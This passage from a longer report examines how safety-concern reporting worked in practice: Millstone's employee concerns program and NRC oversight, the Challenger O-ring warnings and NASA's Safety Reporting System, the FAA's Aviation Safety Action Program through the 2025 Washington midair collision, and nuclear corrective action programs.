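A task force of volunteers from across the site, including union members and contractors, designed the new program. Its staff would write down each concern and check the wording with the person who raised it. They would then assess how serious the concern was, investigate it, and keep that person informed. By April 1998 the office had about 25 people, many of them contractors with experience of similar programs. A separate panel of employees monitored the office and reported directly to the head of the nuclear business, according to Callan's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998).

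Adding staff did not fix the program immediately. In July 1997 Little Harbor reported that the office was not following its own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees were losing confidence in it. The employee panel also struggled, because most of its members served part-time until October.

That summer managers dismissed two contract workers in the department that looked after motor-operated valves. The concerns program and Little Harbor each investigated, and both concluded that the dismissals were retaliation. The company reversed the dismissals and reported the finding to the NRC in September 1997. The agency's own investigators confirmed it, and the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* proposed fines of $88,000. The new concerns program had failed to prevent retaliation, but it had ruled against its own company's managers,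 and the NRC had learned of its conclusion within months. Blanch's case had taken more than three years to reach a proposed fine.

The company then set up an executive review board to examine proposed reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals before managers carried them out. The board asked whether an action might be retaliation and whether colleagues would see it that way. It could stop a dismissal before it happened, while the 1978 law let workers challenge one afterwards.

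### How the NRC judged recovery

The company set itself four tests for restarting:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers assess and resolve them effectively.
- The concerns program deals with issues that employees cannot settle elsewhere.
- Managers find and fix parts of the site where people do not feel free to speak.

Little Harbor broke these down into 12 features of a strong safety culture and graded each from red (significant weakness) to green (world class). It based the grades partly on structured interviews with workers from every department, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. By April 1998 it rated the company acceptable on all four tests. Of the concerns program users it contacted, 88 percent said they would use it again, though this figure leaves out anyone who had been too afraid or too skeptical to try it.

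NRC staff also compared the number of concerns that reached the company with the number of allegations that reached the agency:

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Confirmed by April 1998 | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Confirmed by April 1998 | 14 | 10 |
| Still open in April 1998 | 21 | 24 |

Millstone generated more allegations in 1997 than any other US nuclear site. Callan did not see this as a sign of failure, because managers were urging staff to speak up and the company was receiving many more concerns than the NRC. The number of company cases doubled while the share confirmed stayed at about 55 percent, which suggests the extra concerns were as well founded as the earlier ones. But the number of allegations can be read in opposite ways. Nine months later, NRC staff cited a fall in allegations as evidence that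 the workplace had improved.

The company also tracked the number of groups with serious problems in their working relationships, which fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998. By then, however, the company was no longer adding groups whose problems it caught early. NRC staff accepted the change but cautioned that the total might no longer be a very useful indicator.

The commissioners authorized Unit 3 to restart on June 15, 1998, and it did so in July. Unit 2 followed in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. Galatis had left in 1996 with a severance agreement, according to Christianity Today, which put the cost of repairs at Millstone at no less than $1 billion. In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for a range of violations, the agency's largest penalty at the time. The fine was small compared with the cost of the shutdown and Northeast's annual revenue of $3.7 billion.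 The company had committed further violations after the earlier $100,000 fines.

The NRC was still dealing with the older retaliation cases in March 1999, when its reviewers found enough evidence of discrimination in two of three cases. They advised against further penalties because the company appeared to have corrected the problem. In April the agency nevertheless issued a notice of violation and four letters of reprimand to Millstone managers over the treatment of three employees between 1993 and 1995. It later withdrew one letter after a manager supplied new evidence that he was not responsible (NRC, 2000).

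In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the outside supervision. Surveys remained positive and Little Harbor had scaled back its role, but Travers noted "some fragility" in the programs and wanted independent audits to continue through a coming reorganization. The NRC lifted the order that March. Northeast planned to hire Little Harbor for the audits, which meant dropping the one-year ban on further work. NRC staff had no objection, since they considered the firm's reports suitably critical and local residents trusted it.

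## 1985 to 1987: the Challenger warnings and NASA's new reporting system

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. The engineers had been warning their own managers since the previous summer about the part they feared would fail in the cold. But they had only one night to stop the launch, while George Galatis had years to press his complaint at Millstone.

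### What the O-rings did

Crews at the launch site assembled each of the shuttle's two boosters from four steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second meant as a backup. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. The same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap over about six-tenths of a second, so the rubber had to spring back into shape quickly to keep the gap sealed.

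Rubber O-rings spring back more slowly when they are cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold one to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), a compressed O-ring is five times more responsive in returning to its shape at 75°F than at 30°F. On launch day, the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke came out of the joint less than a second after ignition, and flame was visible at about 58 seconds.

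### The memos of 1985

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments and left soot behind the ring. Thiokol told NASA in February that cold made such leaks more likely, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time of NASA's top-level review that month, an 18-page analysis had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

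Thiokol then tested how well the rubber ring stayed in contact with moving metal. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June Thiokol took apart a booster from an April flight. In the nozzle joint, the first O-ring had never sealed and gas had eroded the backup. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that if this happened in a joint between two segments, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", and that failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team, which Lund announced three weeks later. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, wrote that the problem had "lately become acute" and proposed thicker shims and larger O-rings as quick fixes.

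By October the team was struggling to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system, began a report with "HELP!", and Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting the work. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

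NASA's tracking system did not stop the flights either. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, imposed a launch constraint, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although Thiokol's team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he had done it "because I was asked to". Mulloy said he rejected the request, but on January 23 Marshall staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

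### The night of January 27

Ebeling heard the forecast on the afternoon before the launch and called the engineers together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked them to involve Lund and to make sure engineers, not program managers, made the decision. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

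Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He said that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and that with a limit of 53°F NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by holding its position.

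Instead, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the meeting lasted half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

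Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that the company had tried that night to prove the motor would fail and could not do so.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The NASA managers had not heard the private meeting. Boisjoly had heard it, but he stayed silent because he saw "no point" in doing more, not because he was afraid. In Florida McDonald went on arguing for a delay and told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern. Kilminster, not McDonald, signed the recommendation.

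After Boisjoly and McDonald testified about that night, Thiokol took away much of their responsibility. Members of the Commission and of Congress protested, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left and sued Thiokol unsuccessfully.

### Who knew about the dispute

Testimony to the Rogers Commission shows how far the news traveled before the launch:

| Official | Position | Knowledge of the dispute |
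|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Took part in the call |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Took part in the call |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Heard that some Thiokol staff had objected, and that the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | None |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | None |
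| Gene Thomas | Launch director | None |
| Richard Smith | Director of Kennedy | None |

Lucas was not part of the chain that approved launches, which ran from Mulloy through Reinartz and Aldrich to Moore. Early that evening, Reinartz's deputy had suggested that Reinartz alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that the problem belonged at his level and that he and Thiokol had resolved it.

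### Two explanations

The Commission concluded that the decision process was seriously flawed. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors, and that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". It thought the people deciding would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53°F. However, he and the others were speaking after the accident, when it was easy to be sure.

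The sociologist Diane Vaughan first took the launch for what she called "a typical case of misconduct", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She spent a year reading the hearing transcripts and changed her mind. She told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules" and that the Commission had made a mistake. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) called what had happened the normalization of deviance.

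Each time a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers and managers recorded the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and flew again. They compared each new case with what they had accepted the last time, so the limit on acceptable damage rose without anyone deciding to raise it. At first, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. By 1984 they accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test. When they found that the nozzle ring from the April 1985 flight had lost 0.171 inches, they blamed the leak-check procedure, changed it and kept flying.

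The engineers who objected in January had taken part in this. Boisjoly's main chart the night before the launch was one he had used before, and it included the reasons for continuing to fly. McDonald had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the problem. According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's account, nobody knowingly gambled with lives.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. The Commission also described how NASA and Thiokol came to accept the damage, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, likened accepting it to Russian roulette. The accounts differ mainly over whether managers broke the rules. NASA required staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the 1985 constraint was never reported that high, which is evidence for the Commission's account. But Mulloy could fairly say on January 27 that a cold joint violated no launch rule.

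If the Commission is right, the engineers needed a quick way around Marshall to Aldrich or Moore. NASA also needed a rule requiring lower-level managers to pass a contractor's objection upward even when they thought they had settled it. If Vaughan is right, such a route would have carried few warnings for most of the shuttle's history, because the people who could have used it thought the risk was acceptable. Top officials might also have judged a warning by the same limits. The channel would then need reviewers from outside the program who checked warnings against the original design requirements.

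A briefing in August 1985 suggests that access to NASA's top managers would not have been enough to stop the flights. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of O-ring damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but NASA kept flying.

The other event, on the morning of the launch, concerned ice on the pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him it was safe to fly, because nobody could predict where the ice would go. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division had told his managers to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe. But the managers never said "no-go", and Aldrich went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's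 position had been ambiguous. But the Commission still criticized NASA for appearing to make a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe.

### The flights missing from the argument

The engineers' case also had a weakness under either explanation. On the call, someone pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on an October 1985 flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the 53°F flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he did not have the data to do so.

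The discussion compared only flights on which the rings had suffered damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

NASA and Thiokol could have made this comparison before the launch, but neither did. This weakens the case for the Commission's confidence about what top officials would have done, since Aldrich would have seen the same incomplete evidence. But NASA's usual standard required proof that the shuttle was ready, so the engineers did not need the comparison to justify a delay. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so Thiokol had no evidence that the joint would work below that temperature.

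The gap also fits Vaughan's account. Because the routine was to compare each damaged ring with the last one, nobody had much reason to look at the undamaged ones. When the engineers objected, they had to argue from the records this routine had produced. A channel that only forwarded their charts would have passed on the same gap, so they needed someone with the time and the data to test their concern.

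### The NASA Safety Reporting System

NASA reorganized its safety staff after the accident, under an official who reported directly to the agency's head. In 1987 it also set up the NASA Safety Reporting System (NSRS). Reports went to an independent party, an arrangement NASA copied from the aviation reporting system it already ran for the FAA. NASA said at the time that the NSRS was for people who thought the standard channels had not responded properly to a critical problem, and would not replace those channels. The system took only reports about the shuttle in its first year, and NASA later opened it to all its activities.

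NASA encourages staff to try their local channels first but lets them go straight to the NSRS. The process has four steps:

1. The reporter mails a paper form. NASA employees and contractors on the agency's internal network can also report online.
2. An outside contractor removes anything that could identify the reporter and notifies NASA's program manager within 24 hours.
3. Senior safety officials at headquarters agree on a plan and assign an independent investigator. If the report accuses managers of inaction, the investigation takes place at least one level above them.
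4. NASA closes the case only after completing the agreed repairs.

NASA calls the system anonymous, but people filing reports may leave contact details, which the contractor withholds from NASA and later returns or destroys. However, the NSRS must pass reports of fraud and other crimes to NASA's inspector general, along with the sender's identity. NASA warns that online reports leave traces on its computers and offers mail as an alternative.

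Unlike the aviation system, the NSRS leads to investigations and repairs, because the hazards are NASA's own. But it gives reporters very little feedback. Those who leave contact details get a case number, which they can use to look up a general status on a website, and the rest get nothing. NASA suggests that reporters look for changes in their workplace. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can go to the Labor Department's workplace safety agency.

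There is little evidence on how much staff use the system. NASA expects about 75 reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NASA Streamlines Secret Safety Tips from Space Contractors* (2026). This figure is a forecast of paperwork rather than a count of reports received, and it does not show how many reports lead to repairs. A low number could mean that local channels settle most problems, or that few people know about the NSRS or trust it.

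A report to the NSRS the day before the Challenger launch could hardly have stopped it. Ebeling's meeting began about 21 hours before the launch, and the contractor that receives the reports now has 24 hours to tell NASA about each one. The system might have helped in the summer of 1985, when an investigator from outside the booster program would have had almost six months to follow up Boisjoly's memo. NASA adopted a formal procedure for engineers who object to a pending decision only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

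## 1997 to 2026: the Aviation Safety Action Program

In January 1997 the FAA published rules for the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report their mistakes to their own company instead of to NASA. A committee can investigate and recommend fixes, which NASA does not do. In return, the FAA and the company agree not to punish honest mistakes. Most large US airlines joined. Their pilots reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before a midair collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

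### The agreement and the committee

USAir, American and Alaska Airlines had already tested the idea. After a safety conference in January 1995, the government promised standard rules. The FAA issued them in *Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP)* (1997), a circular that began a two-year trial.

Each program is based on a written agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. Joining is voluntary, and any party can leave at any time. An agreement typically covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics.

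The event review committee has one member from each party: a company manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. It handles a report in five steps:

1. It decides whether the program covers the report.
2. It investigates, interviewing the reporter if necessary.
3. It looks for the hazard behind the event.
4. It recommends corrective action, such as training for the reporter or a new checklist for the company.
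5. It replies to the reporter and closes the case once the reporter has completed any training.

The committee works by consensus, which means each member must find a decision acceptable, even if some do not think it is the best one. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), the second revision of the circular, warns that the program "will ultimately fail" if managers take away their representatives' discretion to make these decisions. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation, or about someone's qualifications or medical fitness, the FAA member decides alone, so the union can argue its view in these cases but cannot block the decision.

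The committee has less power over the company than over the reporter. A pilot who refuses the recommended training loses the program's protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the third revision, allows a company to change or decline a recommendation about its own operations, and the program's manager records the reason. In 2002, a company that failed to correct a hazard to the committee's satisfaction would ordinarily lose its program.

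### One missed altitude

Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 14,000 feet. The first officer sets 15,000 in the autopilot by mistake, and the captain does not catch it. The pilots notice the error at 14,600 feet and descend. No other aircraft is near, and the controller says nothing. That evening both file ASAP reports.

The FAA calls these reports "sole-source" because it has no other evidence of the mistake. The committee learns that the clearance came while the captain was reading a checklist. It accepts the reports, sends both pilots for training on checking altitude settings, and suggests that the airline move the checklist to a quieter part of the climb. The FAA takes no action. The airline cannot use the reports to discipline the pilots, and the training should stay out of their personnel files. These terms are better for pilots than those for reports to NASA, which still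 allow the FAA to find that a pilot broke a rule.

Under the 2020 circular, different facts would lead to different results:

| Change to the facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Radar recorded the error and the controller reported it | The committee can still accept the reports, and the FAA then takes no action. The airline may discipline the pilots, but only on evidence it obtained independently. |
| The pilots report three weeks late, and nobody else knew | The committee can accept the reports. Lateness does not matter. |
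| The pilots report three weeks late, and radar had recorded the error | The committee decides whether accepting the reports is in the best interest of safety. |
| The captain deliberately climbed too high to get above some clouds | The committee excludes the captain's report. The FAA may investigate, using basic facts such as the flight number and the apparent violation, but it must find its own evidence. |
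| The captain had been drinking | The committee excludes the captain's report. The FAA and the airline can use everything in it, and the FAA may send it to the police. |
| Only the captain files a report | The committee may invite the first officer to file one. If the first officer does not, the case goes to the FAA for investigation. |

A captain who broke an altitude limit to deal with an emergency could still receive protection. The FAA calls one group of exclusions the "Big Five": alcohol, drugs, substance abuse, crime and deliberate falsification. Reports of these can become evidence against the people who filed them, so the program is unlikely to attract many such reports.

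### Honest mistakes and recklessness

An organization has a just culture if it does not punish people for honest mistakes but holds them responsible for reckless or deliberate violations. The FAA has distinguished between the two in three ways.

The 1997 circular excluded conduct that showed "substantial disregard" for safety, which meant falling far short of the care expected of someone with that person's certificate and experience. A bad enough mistake could be excluded whatever the pilot was thinking. The 2000 and 2002 versions instead excluded "intentional disregard for safety", but did not define the phrase. The 2020 version defines intentional conduct as doing something while knowing that it is prohibited, and reckless conduct as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety".

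Two examples in the FAA's 2002 circular show that whether a committee accepts a report can depend on what the person knew. In one, a mechanic used the wrong lubricant on a rudder part because his manual was out of date. The committee accepted his report and had the maintenance department change how it distributed manual updates. In the other, a newly hired mechanic knowingly used an unapproved lubricant on the orders of a supervisor who wanted to avoid a delay. The committee excluded the report, and the case went back to the FAA for possible action against both the mechanic and the supervisor.

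The second result follows from the rule, but it means ASAP gives new employees little reason to report a supervisor's order once they have obeyed it under pressure. Those employees may know things about management that the company and the FAA need to hear.

### What each revision changed

| Subject | 1997 | 2000 | 2002 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review committee | Usual but optional | Usual but optional | Required | Required |
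| Late report, no other evidence | Left to each agreement | Excluded if the person should have known of the violation | Accepted | Accepted |
| Repeated violation | FAA decides | Committee decides | Accepted | Committee may exclude it |
| Accepted report, other evidence proves the violation | Usually a warning notice or letter of correction | Usually a warning notice or letter of correction | Warning notice or letter of correction | No FAA action |

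The FAA judged that the early programs had improved safety, so its *Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP)* (2000) turned the trial into a standing program for the whole industry. It also barred companies from using the content of a report to discipline its author, except in cases involving, for example, alcohol or crime. The main text of the 1997 circular did not include this limit.

The 2002 revision drew on experience from more than two dozen programs and on advice from a committee of airlines, unions and FAA managers. Accepting late sole-source reports made sense, because rejecting them would discourage people from revealing mistakes that the FAA would never otherwise discover. But the FAA became stricter about deliberate acts. Under the 2000 rules, a qualified employee who intentionally disregarded safety faced at most a warning notice or letter of correction if the only evidence came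 from that employee. From 2002, the review committee had to exclude such reports and refer the events to the FAA.

The next revision took much longer. In *Advisory Circular for Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2014), the notice published with the draft, the FAA said it aimed to clarify the policy and encourage more companies to join. It issued the final text in March 2020. By then it had stopped sending warning notices and letters of correction for accepted reports, and a 2018 law had required committees to presume that a report was valid unless they found a reason to exclude it. The new text extended the program beyond airlines and repair stations to other companies, and the program later included Boeing's factories.

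Protection against public disclosure grew stronger too. In 1997 the FAA could offer only the existing exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. By 2020 a federal statute and an FAA order specifically shielded ASAP information. This reassures employees who file reports but makes the program hard for outsiders to evaluate.

### How much the reports reveal

ASAP had only a few programs in 2000, according to *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, an FAA-sponsored guide by the American Institutes for Research. By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 agreements. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), a report to Congress, found that 62 of the 94 airlines it covered participated. The others most often cited their small size or limited resources as the reason they did not, and four cited disagreements with a union.

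NASA forecasts that airlines will forward it more than 100,000 reports a year, which gives a rough idea of the volume. The number that describe events nobody else would have discovered is harder to determine. The 2000 circular described the data in general as "otherwise unobtainable", while later versions say this only of "much" of it, and none gives a percentage. When the FAA asked airlines about the benefits of ASAP, they mentioned access to such data most often, but only 16 times, and their answers are opinions. A published count of sole-source reports would be better evidence.

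### The death at El Paso

On January 16, 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while tracing an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine at high power. The aircraft was still at the passenger gate. Within 24 hours the pilots submitted the accident to their airline's ASAP, and the program's committee accepted it. An FAA inspector who thought the pilots had been reckless complained to the Transportation Department's auditors.

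*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), a report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the rules had not barred the committee from accepting a report about a fatal accident. The committee rejected a similar request from the other mechanics involved. The pilots received warning letters for "careless operation". FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 fine against the airline, and the NTSB listed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics as a contributing factor.

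The committee's FAA member had flown for the same airline. He later gave the airline and the union a copy of the other inspector's confidential complaint. The auditors also found that he did not see the pilots' report until the committee met a week after the accident, although the airline and the union had received it immediately.

The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP. They argued that the program existed to uncover hidden problems and that investigators would examine an accident anyway. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview, and that a committee could recommend fixes before investigators finished. The auditors answered that professionals had a duty to be candid with federal investigators, who usually arrived within hours.

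Pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting program in 1975, which supports the FAA's point about candor. But a committee can collect people's accounts quickly without protecting them from all consequences. The FAA had itself proposed excluding accidents in its *Proposed Advisory Circular (AC) 120-XX, Air Transportation Partnership for Safety Programs* (1996), but it dropped this exclusion from the 1997 circular and did not restore it in 2020. It did agree to clarify "intentional disregard for safety" by the end of 2009, but it did not issue the revised circular until 2020.

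The audit also criticized how little the FAA learned from the reports. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary described only three safety improvements and did not describe the other reports. Airlines kept the data on their own computers, and the FAA had no national database for spotting trends. Altitude errors and missed checklist items appeared quarter after quarter, which the auditors took as a sign of ineffective programs. Repeated reports could also mean that pilots were still willing to admit common mistakes, but the FAA was not checking which was true.

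### Pilots leave over discipline

Between 2006 and 2009, pilots at four airlines left the program because they thought it punished people who reported. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Delta's pilots withdrew in December 2006. Their union objected when the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports or sent them for check rides, in which an examiner tests their flying. Managers said the union expected a "hands-off" policy. The pilots returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging.

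American and the union could not agree on when managers could discipline a pilot for a reported event that they had also learned about from outside the program. Pilots at US Airways and Comair left the program over similar disagreements. US Airways had restored its agreement by the time the audit appeared in May 2009, and American was working on one. By January 2011 the FAA listed all four airlines as having an ASAP, although the list does not show which employees each program covered.

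FAA guidance allowed a committee to require training and an airline to act on its own evidence. But many pilots regarded extra training as punishment, according to their union. The American Institutes for Research advises companies and unions to discuss discipline openly before they sign an agreement.

Some people thought that ASAP should not lead to any corrective action. In the FAA's annual reviews, 50 percent of respondents in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007 said that people saw it as an amnesty program. These percentages may represent very few people, since the 2006 review had only 12 participants.

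### Whether to let people off

The argument for leniency is strongest when nobody else knows about the mistake. If the pilots in the example had kept quiet, the FAA would not have known about the violation and could not have punished them. The FAA therefore gives up almost nothing by promising not to punish them, and it learns about a badly timed checklist.

When radar has already recorded the error, the FAA gives up a penalty it could have imposed, but it gets the pilots' explanation, which radar cannot supply. If protection depended on what others had recorded, pilots would have to guess at that before deciding whether to report, and cautious ones might say nothing.

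The argument against ASAP is that people who expect forgiveness may take less care. A review team appointed by the Transportation Secretary warned in 2008 that companies would have less incentive to comply if the FAA let them disclose the same violation repeatedly. Committee members may also know the people they judge, as at El Paso, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the members are too lenient. The auditors offered no evidence that ASAP had made pilots careless, but they could not have tested this properly because confidentiality rules denied them access to the airlines' records.

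Corrective training partly addresses the objection, because reporters still have to fix what they did wrong. The case for leniency is weakest after a death, because investigators will collect the facts anyway and the victim's family and colleagues have reason to expect an independent judgment.

Both sides of this argument assume that someone acts on the reports. If nobody does, the FAA has given up its penalties for little gain in safety.

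### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter just before landing at Reagan National. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the Potomac River and passed beneath the approach to the jet's runway. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing jet.

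Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the investigators' analysis as chair of the NTSB. It lists many earlier signs of danger near the airport:

| Source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
| Controllers' version of ASAP | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 reports on all subjects |
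| Cockpit collision alarms telling pilots to maneuver | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Radar tracks of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet of an airplane |
| FAA system for detecting risky traffic | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |

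Soon after the accident, FlightGlobal reported Homendy's figure of 15,214 "close-proximity events" over 39 months, which she attributed to a voluntary reporting system. That is about 390 a month, which matches the FAA's automatic detection system and far exceeds the number of staff reports. About 18 ASAP reports a year could not have shown how common the encounters were, but they described causes that investigators later examined, including helicopters flying too high and controllers handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time. Radar data showed that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

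No organization combined this information. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft were coming to each other. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing program, and its brigade safety manager said nobody had filed a near-miss report about other aircraft. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airplane's collision alarm, and one changed its procedures once it found out. Similarly, in 1974, United's warning did not reach TWA.

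The FAA had access to both the reports and the position data, but its reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally search for voluntary reports. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its detection system flagged 874 events around the airport, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers suggested moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the suggestion in later years, but members recalled that senior managers never explained why nothing changed. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

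An ASAP committee could not have moved the route either, because the route was controlled by the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers. A committee can recommend changes to its own airline and pass wider problems to FAA management. The investigators concluded that the Air Traffic Organization "was made aware of, and had multiple opportunities to identify the risk". The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations for reducing the danger of a midair collision.

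Controllers said they were comfortable using the reporting system and raising concerns with managers at the tower. But other staff in the Air Traffic Organization feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and some would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One specialist described being harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. Protections for people who report errors may not help those who challenge how managers run an operation.

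The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On March 14, 2025, it removed that section of Route 4 from its charts, more than a decade after the near miss that prompted controllers to ask for the change.

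## 2002 to 2026: how nuclear concerns programs work and how the regulator checks them

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the water, which is under very high pressure when the reactor runs. Staff had recorded rusty deposits on the lid during earlier refueling shutdowns, but the plant had restarted without removing all of them. This time it stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then.

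The staff who recorded the deposits had used the ordinary route for reporting a fault. The company's mistakes came later, in judging the evidence and deciding how much to do about it. The NRC therefore began to check more closely how plants handle problems that employees have already reported. In 2005 it also published guidance on encouraging employees to report problems, but it left concerns programs voluntary. In October 2026 the agency announced that staff in two departments at Palisades, a Michigan plant preparing to restart, were hesitant to raise safety concerns. There were already signs of this in the plant's own concerns program.

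### The corrective action program

Most problems at a nuclear plant never reach the ECP. Staff report them to the corrective action program, which handles everything from a dripping valve to a failed emergency pump. Federal quality rules require plants to find and correct faults that could affect safety. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow, describes what a good program does:

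1. An employee who notices a problem writes a condition report, even if the problem seems minor.
2. If safety equipment may be affected, control-room operators hear about it promptly and decide whether the equipment can still do its job.
3. The company ranks the problem by its importance to safety.
4. For the most serious problems, it finds the root cause and looks for the same fault elsewhere.
5. It makes the repair and, for the most serious problems, checks later that the repair worked.

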